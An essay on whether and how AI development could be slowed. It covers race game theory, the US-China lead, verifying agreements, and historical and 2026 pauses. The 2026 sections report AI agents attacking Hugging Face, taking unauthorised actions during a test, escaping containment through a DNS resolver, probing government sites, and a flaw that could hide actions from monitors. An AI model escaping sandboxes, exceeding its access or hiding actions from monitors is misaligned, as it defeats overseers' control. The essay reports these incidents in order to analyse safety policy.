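A slowdown could fail because one company or country refuses to join and takes the lead. How serious this objection is depends on what each rival would do if it knew the others' choices. Suppose two rivals, A and B, can each slow down or race. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, in invented units.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
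| A races | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

A gets 2 more by racing than by slowing down, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 4, although they would get 6 if both slowed down. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses that term for the American companies' position.

Now suppose that if either rival races, there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The expected payoffs then fall by 40% in the three cells where at least one rival races.

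| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 6, 6 | 1.2, 4.8 |
| A races | 4.8, 1.2 | 2.4, 2.4 |

A still does better by racing if B races, but now does better by slowing down if B slows down. This is a *stag hunt*, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe passes 25%.

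A's choice then depends heavily on how much it trusts B to slow down. If the chance of catastrophe is 40%, A should slow down if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. At 30%, A would need to be 78% sure that B will slow down, and at 50%, only 33% sure. Both rivals also have to believe in the danger. If B puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, racing alone is worth 7.2 to B, so B races whatever A does, and A has no reason to hold back.

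*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even an enormous shared danger would not restrain the race, because the possible loss appears in every player's payoff and so cancels out when a player compares waiting with going ahead. In the table, the loss cancels out only if B races, because A then faces a 40% risk whatever it does. If B slows down, A faces a risk only if it races. Even when B races, the loss can fail to cancel out if a second racer adds enough danger. For example, if one racer creates a 30% risk and two create a 70% risk, A gets 1.4 by slowing down while B races and 1.2 by racing too.

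The result also depends on the value of winning. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that competition with China is not a race and is not worth running. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 8, the original table would be a stag hunt even without a catastrophe. But some games reward carelessness more than mine does. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop unsafely each expect 68 points before counting the risk of losing everything, compared with 59 for two who always develop safely. Developing safely is better for both only if that risk exceeds about 13%.

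Some company leaders describe preferences that fit a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. A company risks little when its leader says this while no such agreement is on offer, so these answers are only weak evidence of what either would do.

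### More teams, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses how careful to be by picking a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

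A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

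s = μ/(en)

or at full safety, if this comes to more than 1. The table gives the chance of disaster, 1 − s, along with the results of the model's formulas for better-informed teams.

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
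| 5 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners in deciding who wins. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. The more capability matters relative to cutting corners, the safer the race is, because cutting corners gains a team less.

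Surprisingly, teams are safest when they don't know how close their rivals are, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. This result assumes that teams choose their safety level once and for all, and can't promise to slow down if the others do or speed up again if the others cheat. It may therefore not be a good argument against making companies reveal their progress.

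### When rivals can respond

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time and see each other's progress. Safety advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed, and disaster threatens only while the leading firm is ahead of it. A firm's profit grows at rate a when it advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate b when its rival does. In the simplest case, the risk of disaster is a constant λ a year whenever the leader is ahead of safety, and there are three possibilities:

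- If λ is below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are stable, as in a stag hunt.
- If λ is above (1 − g)a, a safe pace is stable and constant racing is not.

Suppose that a is 20% a year, b is 15%, and safety advances at half of top speed. The limits are then 2.5% and 10% a year. The range between them, where the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, is (1 − g)b wide. It would disappear if a rival's progress did not harm a firm's profits. If safety advanced at three quarters of top speed, the limits would fall to 1.25% and 5%. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, as well as reducing the danger directly.

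Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress for long enough, it can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. With the same numbers, a 10% discount rate and a 3% annual risk of disaster, the formula in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* implies that a firm gains by cheating if it can hide its progress for about eleven months. At a 5% risk, the firm would have to hide its progress for nearly five years. Information about a rival's progress is therefore useful when firms can act on it, which is why this model supports openness and *Racing to the Precipice* does not. Evaluators working inside the companies are one way to provide that information.

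Better monitoring may not always help. *Racing to Ruin* models a race in which stopping is permanent and each firm suspects that its rival may be of a type that never stops. Firms race until disaster strikes if trust is low, but two reasonable firms rarely race forever if it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, both outcomes are possible, and somewhat faster detection can make things worse because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still.

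In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and the share for speed grows with the number of firms. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect advanced AI to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if a catastrophe occurred, so it may as well try to win. More hopefully, UChicago Harris's summary of the paper (2026) reports that a firm that convincingly commits itself to a slower, safer path should lead its competitors to slow down too. This depends on the commitment being convincing, and a promise that the firm can quietly reverse is a weak commitment.

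A government can change the payoffs for companies within its own country. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of more than 2 for racing makes slowing down the better choice for both companies, even if they don't trust each other. No authority can impose such a penalty on the United States and China.

### How long could a leader wait?

Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give the lead to China, whose open-weight models, which anyone can download, are catching up. Most public estimates of how far China trails the frontier compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index. The gap in score was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

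The true gap may be larger than general test scores suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. These figures do not measure the national lead exactly, since companies in both countries may have better unreleased models.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) explains why catching up would take longer than the current lead. While the leader advances, the follower makes much of its progress by copying. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy and must do the rest of the work itself.

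Let G be the capability gap, m the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and δ the share of the gap that copying closes in a month. The follower then advances at m + δG, and it catches up with a leader that has stopped after

ln(1 + δG/m)/δ

months. With a six-month lead and a year to catch up, copying must supply about 80% of the follower's present progress. The follower would close about 70% of the gap in the first six months and need another six for the rest.

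### Would slowing American companies slow China?

The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to *distil* (train their own models on the outputs of) and worse algorithms and models to steal. The project therefore suggests that the United States could start with domestic limits and seek an international agreement afterwards.

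Under Gan's equations, if the leader slows to a new steady speed, the follower eventually slows to the same speed, provided that the follower's own research is slower than that. Otherwise, the follower overtakes the leader. The table assumes that the follower would take a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

| Lead now | Follower's progress that comes from copying | Slowest speed that keeps the leader ahead | Eventual lead if the leader halves its speed |
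|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 6% of present speed | 3.7 months |
| 6 months | 80% | 20% of present speed | 4.5 months |
| 8 months | 58% | 42% of present speed | 2.3 months |

If the Project's two estimates are right, American companies could go at half speed without China overtaking them, and Chinese progress would eventually halve as well. The longest lead is the least secure, because a follower that is eight months behind and still needs only a year to catch up must be doing a lot of its own research.

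Nobody has measured how much Chinese companies copy, which is the argument's weak point. Gan infers the amount from the Project's guess about catch-up time, so the inferred amount can't support that guess. A steady gap of several months isn't good evidence of copying either, since a follower that copied nothing could show the same pattern if its computing power grew as fast as the leader's. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up over time, the follower's own research amounts to what 1.7% of the leader's computing power would produce, which seems low for a country with several large AI companies. If copying supplied only 41% of the follower's initial progress, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months, and with no copying at all it would catch up in six.

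The kind of domestic limit also matters. Gan simulated several kinds of limit on the leader while the follower kept racing. The starting scenario was the same as before, with the leader alone having a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe if it develops AI at full speed. The results depend on whether the first country to finish can protect everyone from the other's AI.

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe if the winner ends the danger | Chance if both countries carry on to the end |
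|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months at the start and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Gives 5% of computing power to capability research, 25% to safety and the rest to customers | 41% | 86% |
| Uses only older models for its research | 87% | 97% |
| Slows down just enough to stay under a monthly risk limit | 97% | 99% |

The monthly limit does badly because it slows the leader near the end, when its AI is most dangerous. The follower can then catch up, leaving two very dangerous projects instead of one. An early pause avoids this by using the lead before either country has such powerful AI. The results in the right-hand column are a serious problem for any domestic slowdown, because a country's own caution does little about dangerous AI that others build.

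### How to check an agreement

A longer slowdown would need China's participation, and its position on a joint limit is unclear. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese government's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (July 2025) called for international cooperation on AI safety, but it also promoted faster development and did not propose a limit on capability. The July 2026 statement on pacing doesn't show what Chinese companies think, since its best-known signatories work for American ones.

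Neither country would have to take the other's word that it was keeping to an agreement. Frontier training needs many thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. Under the AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement, as Gan describes it, each country declares its computing power and opens its research to the other. Inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

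The lower the limit on the size of training runs, the harder it is to enforce. An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 of them 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts for each chip, including cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would take only 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts in the same time, and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Inspectors enforcing that limit would need to know where nearly all the advanced chips were, ideally from the factory onwards, because looking for large data centres would not be enough.

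Counting chips also does not show what they are being used for. A declared data centre may be serving customers or secretly training a better model, so inspectors need access to records of the work. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security. An inspector who can see enough to rule out a secret training run may also see military uses, or algorithms worth stealing. AI inspections could therefore speed up the copying that a leader wants to prevent.

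In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) recommend building an "off switch" before anyone decides to use it. It would consist of the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and stop dangerous AI development. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not the Barnett who warned of an indefinite pause.) They also consider a world without an agreement, in which countries hold AI back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. This needs less cooperation than an agreement, but countries must be able to see and damage each other's projects, and must still keep the technology from terrorists. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high.

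### Why an agreement to pause runs out

A pause would become harder to maintain if countries kept adding chips, even if they all complied fully. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan assumes that two countries stop improving their models but that their computing power doubles every six months. The capability gap stays the same, but the trailing country has more chips to use if it breaks the agreement later. It would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year of compliance and 5.7 months after two. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover cheating and respond.

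To find out how long the agreement could last, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats without a timely discovery. A discovery leads the other country to restart, so the cheater gets 1.0. Cheating then stops being attractive if the chance of discovery in time is at least 32%, because

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

At the start, monitoring that takes an average of 31 months to uncover a violation would be enough. After two years, the average would have to be 15 months or less. Better monitoring costs more, and no country will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from having an agreement instead of a race. In the main example, the cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months.

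| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | It cannot start |

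The payoffs and monitoring costs are invented, so the dates are not forecasts. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because it depends only on growing computing power and a fixed gap. If the agreement also stopped computing power from growing, the follower's catch-up time in the model would stay at 12 months. A limit on new data centres, such as the gigawatt cap some advocates propose, would therefore help preserve an agreement as well as slow AI directly.

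Two of Gan's assumptions are questionable. The first is that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss. In the same simulation, the leader restarts and still reaches the most advanced AI first, and if only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat. The second is that the leader will restart if it catches the follower cheating. If a race carries the scenario's own 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting, and the follower knows it. The threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. Countries that fear AI that much would need some other penalty for cheating, such as trade sanctions.

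### Who has to join

A company or country that is ahead can give up some of its lead by slowing down, without anyone else's agreement. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause by the leader alone leaves a 29% risk of catastrophe, and Chinese participation lowers this only to 27%. If the scenario is roughly right, China's refusal to join is a poor argument against the first year of delay but a good one against a longer delay, because the follower would overtake a leader that was still waiting. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%, which the leader could not achieve alone.

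These figures assume that whoever finishes first can protect everyone from the follower's AI. Without that assumption, a pause by the leader alone leaves a 94% risk, and even a joint 24-month pause leaves 79%, because the follower eventually resumes with less safety knowledge. Reducing that risk requires the follower to adopt better safety measures, whether or not it agrees to slow down. The leader could help by publishing its safety research while keeping secret the methods that make models more capable.

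An American slowdown still has to include all the leading American companies. A company that slowed down alone could lose staff and customers to the others, which are much closer behind it than China is. Congress could pass a law requiring them all to slow down, without Chinese consent. Better security would allow a longer slowdown before China caught up. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader extends the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15.

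A halt lasting decades would work only if nearly everyone who could build dangerous AI joined it. At first that might mean two governments and a handful of companies, since few others have enough chips. As computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve, more countries and eventually smaller groups would have to join too.

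## What happened when people tried to slow a technology

Scientists, governments and companies have all deliberately stopped promising work, for periods ranging from less than two weeks to almost thirty years, even though race models make restraint look fragile. Grace lists about ten valuable technologies, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and several kinds of genetic research, that people have developed far more slowly than they could have because of safety or ethical concerns. She concludes that such caution is common. But she was collecting examples of restraint, so her list cannot show how often attempts at restraint fail.

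### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974, he and ten other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

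The request had no legal force and depended on the cooperation of perhaps a few hundred molecular biologists, many of whom knew one another and relied on the same journals and funders. As far as anyone knows, they all complied.

In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with some lawyers and journalists. The scientists ended the seven-month moratorium and replaced it with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. They also agreed to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and Roy Curtiss's laboratory in Alabama then spent about a year breeding a suitable strain. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules binding on the researchers it funded. It began to relax them within three years, as evidence grew that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

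The researchers had almost no commercial reason to cheat. Genentech, the first big company in the field, began in April 1976, more than a year after Asilomar. Researchers followed the rules less strictly once there was a prize to win. In 1977, a San Francisco team racing to copy the insulin gene admitted using a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH certified it as safe.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

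Some gain-of-function research makes a virus more dangerous or more contagious to study how it might evolve. In 2011, two teams produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012 and later extended it to a year.

A longer pause followed in October 2014, after a series of accidents at American government laboratories. The White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The government could do this alone because it paid for the work. It asked privately funded researchers to stop too, but could not force them, and the pause did not cover other countries. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the NIH later let ten of them continue.

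The government used the pause for two public conferences, a review by an expert advisory board and a risk assessment of about a thousand pages. The assessment mostly compared risks with one another, because the data on laboratory accidents were too poor to estimate how likely a disaster was. The pause ended in December 2017, after three years and two months, when the government adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects individually. Scientists still disagreed about whether the experiments were worth the risk, though officials had agreed on who should decide. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another suspension of funding.

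### Human cloning

When Scottish researchers announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, many people expected somebody to clone a human next. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning within two weeks. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against it in 1998, and dozens of countries have since banned it. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005, and the United States still has no federal ban. In almost thirty years, nobody has shown credible evidence of a cloned baby.

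The European treaty coordinated some of this restraint, but countries that never signed it have also held back, so Grace is only partly right to describe it as restraint without explicit coordination between countries.

Scientists have not given up much by choosing not to clone people. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a Chinese team that cloned monkeys in 2018 transferred 79 embryos to get two healthy animals. Trying this with people would cause many miscarriages and probably some severely ill children, to provide a service that few parents want. Scientists have also continued more useful related work, such as cloning embryos to obtain stem cells. The restraint was not meant to allow time for anything in particular, and it has no condition for ending, so it resembles a halt more than a pause.

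### How these cases differ from AI

| | Commercial value at the time | How outsiders could detect a breach | Who could do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Almost none until 1976 | Mostly when the researchers published | A few hundred researchers |
| Gain-of-function research | Little | Easily in federal grants, hardly at all in private or foreign laboratories | A few dozen laboratories |
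| Human cloning | Little | A DNA test after the birth | Many well-equipped laboratories and fertility clinics |
| Frontier AI | More than $1 trillion for each of the two leading companies | Large data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not | A handful of companies, mainly in two countries |

AI should be easier to slow in one respect, because far fewer organisations can train a frontier model than could attempt to clone a person. The main difference is the money at stake. None of the biological pauses threatened a large existing business, whereas OpenAI, according to Basu, was reportedly seeking funds in September 2026 at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion.

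Catching a cheat in AI is also harder than the table suggests. Biologists in these fields worked largely for recognition, which they could get only by revealing what they had done. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui made the first gene-edited babies in 2018, he announced it himself, and China sent him to prison. An AI company, however, can profit from a secret model by using it to build the next one.

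### The open letter of March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and for governments to impose one if the companies did not quickly agree. It proposed that developers and outside experts use the pause to write shared safety rules.

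No leading company agreed to the pause, and no government imposed one. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but this was OpenAI's own schedule, not a response to the letter. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated his own AI company.

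Berg had asked for something similar in his letter and got it. His co-signers included many of the people who would otherwise have done the experiments, so by signing they had already put a large part of the moratorium into effect. Most of those who signed the 2023 letter had no frontier training to stop, and the letter gave companies no assurance that their rivals would stop too. The employees' statement of July 2026 was closer to Berg's letter in who signed it, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

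### Promises to stop at a threshold

Later in 2023, some companies promised to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, published that September, set out levels of danger loosely based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle germs. The company would pause training if it lacked the safeguards for the next level. In December, OpenAI published a framework under which it would stop developing any model that still posed a "critical" risk after safeguards.

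Both companies have since made their promises more flexible. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop regardless of what others did. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping alone would not have helped anyone. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it thought that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The race models would predict these changes.

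OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* slowed one model, Astra. The framework requires safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches the Critical threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Some of Astra's training continued in environments that met them. OpenAI released the model about a month later.

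The threshold had a real but limited effect. OpenAI wrote the rule, tested the model and decided when the safeguards were good enough, and nobody outside the company could have extended the one-month delay. A group of staff makes recommendations, which leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

The threshold also did not cover the models that had just attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says Astra took no part in the attack, so models that the company had not rated as Critical carried it out. OpenAI now accepts that it needs an approach that goes beyond the framework.

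Anthropic's actions also didn't match its written promises. Mills and Sabin (2026) mention in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety rules. It paused some training in the summer of 2026, a few months after dropping its promise to pause.

### The stops of 2026

Work or access at a leading company stopped at least five times in 2026.

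| When | What stopped | Who decided | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Access to Anthropic's two most advanced models | US government | 19 days |
| July to August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | OpenAI | Two weeks |
| Summer | Some of Anthropic's training of unreleased models | Anthropic | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI's training and testing of its most capable models | OpenAI | At most 11 days |
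| From November | Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | Until at least January |

The stop in June was the only compulsory one. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to force Anthropic to withdraw the models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The legal publication Lawfare later described the government's new powers over releases as a de facto licensing system. The episode shows that a government can act within days under existing law, which partly answers Amodei's worry about slow legislatures. But the order restricted who could use the models and left Anthropic free to develop better ones, so it didn't directly slow frontier development, though a company that can't sell its best models has less money to develop the next ones.

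OpenAI's two-week pause in July followed the attack on Hugging Face. As OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains, the company separated risky work more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests that let its stronger models use tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it watches. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the pause ended.

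Even so, research at OpenAI did not obviously slow down. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher in mid-August was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. The researchers may have turned to smaller experiments while the large runs were on hold. If so, that shift is a small example of the overhang that critics of a pause fear.

Anthropic paused some training after two incidents of its own. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes one in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The model continued to treat its environment as a simulation even after it found evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic built a system that automatically blocks apparent attempts to escape, and cut off most outgoing internet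 traffic from its computing clusters.

OpenAI's new controls failed within about a month. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found that it could reach a DNS resolver, which turns website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that OpenAI stopped running its most capable models altogether. It promised not to resume training until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system to look for other gaps.

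OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the restart of training to 1 October, eleven days after the escape. The company didn't announce the restart until 23 October, three weeks later. Such a delay would be a serious defect in an agreement between rivals, who need to know promptly when one of them resumes training.

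OpenAI later said that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The company has given no figure for that cost, and its business continued. On 29 September, while the models were still idle, it presented a range of new products at its annual conference. Its rivals had no obligation to pause, and Anthropic had paused weeks earlier for its own reasons.

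All three summer and autumn pauses were for repairs, mostly to containment and monitoring. They gave researchers little time to work on alignment, a harder problem. OpenAI's two pauses lasted at most 25 days in total. In Gan's scenario, a month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3% of all later danger, so 25 days would remove about 7%.

### Agreeing in public, stopping alone

On 12 September, between the summer pauses and OpenAI's second pause, the heads of four leading developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each backed Amodei's call. The Trump adviser David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their call was a bid for regulatory capture or an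 election stunt. Berkowitz adds that nobody in China was changing their mind in the same way.

Nine days later, a lawsuit claimed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI had illegally coordinated a slowdown at the expense of their paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). This is only an allegation, and the companies had already been pausing separately. But the suit gives them another reason to keep pausing separately, even though a joint pause would hurt each of them less.

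Anthropic's delay in November came closest to meeting Sacks's challenge. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as a precaution, not a response to any incident. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. If the company produced such a model every 90 days and did nothing useful during the wait, each cycle would take 104 days, which would slow the company's pace by 13%. The real effect must be smaller because researchers can keep working with the previous model.

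### The White House Accord

The government's main response to the autumn's incidents was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

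- The company monitors its models' capability and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also ensures that the models do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all this work and makes sure that the company corrects what the auditors find.

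None of these commitments limits speed. They do not cap capability or computing power, and they set no condition under which a company must stop training. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. A few days earlier, he had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Under Grace's broad definition, the accord might still count as a slight slowdown, since audits take time and monitoring uses computing power that could otherwise go to research.

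OpenAI restarted training two days after the signing, having decided for itself that its systems were ready. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, published a review they had carried out earlier in the year. According to Reuters, they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since repaired the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. The accord calls for outside assessments of this kind but does not specify what should happen if an evaluator is not satisfied.

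Amodei called the accord only "a start" when he signed it. At the end of November, he was still arguing over what a federal law should contain, and OpenAI's leaders were proposing shared limits on capability that the accord had left out.

### What the successful cases share

Nearly all the stops that lasted required little sacrifice from those who had to stop. In 1974, biologists paused a few kinds of experiment for seven months, and countries that forbid cloning give up almost nothing. The stops were shorter where more money was at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped particular kinds of training for days or weeks and kept selling their existing models. These pauses were also short because the companies were fixing specific faults, so money may not fully explain the difference.

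A pause was also easier to start when few people had to agree to it. One funder could start the gain-of-function pause, and one company could start each of the AI pauses. The recombinant DNA moratorium needed many more people to agree, but they belonged to a close-knit profession whose leaders had already paused their own work. The 2023 letter required every leading company to give up something valuable at the same time, and it gave them no way to check on one another.

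A clear condition for ending a pause seems to affect what the pause achieves more than whether people pause at all. The Asilomar scientists knew they needed a way to contain the bacteria, and they returned to work once they had agreed on one. The gain-of-function pause lasted five times as long without settling the scientific dispute, and the restraint on cloning needs no ending because hardly anyone wants to resume. AI developers can follow Asilomar's example on containment, because they can test a fix by attacking it, but they have no comparable test for alignment.

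A pause can also hold without making anyone safer. The danger that worried Berg's colleagues turned out to be small, so the moratorium may have prevented no accidents, though nobody could have known that in 1974. OpenAI kept to its pause in July, but an agent escaped again in September.

These cases are too few to support a general rule. Even if three out of three independent attempts succeeded, the true success rate could be as low as 37% at the usual 95% level of confidence, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. Explanations of why attempts succeeded are even less reliable. Suppose four out of eight attempts succeeded. A feature that occurred in four of the eight purely by chance would have a 1 in 70 chance of occurring in all the successes and none of the failures. Anyone who checked 20 such features would have a 25% chance of finding at least one that matched the successes by coincidence.

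The real cases are not independent. OpenAI and Anthropic paused in the same summer after similar incidents, and AI safety frameworks borrowed from the biologists. People also remember famous moratoriums better than requests that everybody ignored.

A few examples are enough to refute the claim, roughly Drexler's, that nobody can ever slow a valuable technology. They are much weaker evidence that rival companies could hold back for a year or more with trillions of dollars at stake, because nobody has tried that yet. Anthropic's current delay is a better test than the earlier pauses because no accident prompted it and Anthropic's rivals can use the time to catch up.

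## How a speed limit on AI could be measured and enforced

The AI companies that paused training in 2026 decided for themselves what to stop and when to start again, but a slowdown that binds rivals needs a rule that outsiders can check. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes three kinds of rule. *Input limits* reduce the resources, mainly computing power, that companies put into making better models. *Safety gates* require a company to meet a safety standard before it develops anything more capable. *Speed limits* cap the amount of progress in a given time. Leicht thinks lasting control of the pace will take all three in sequence.

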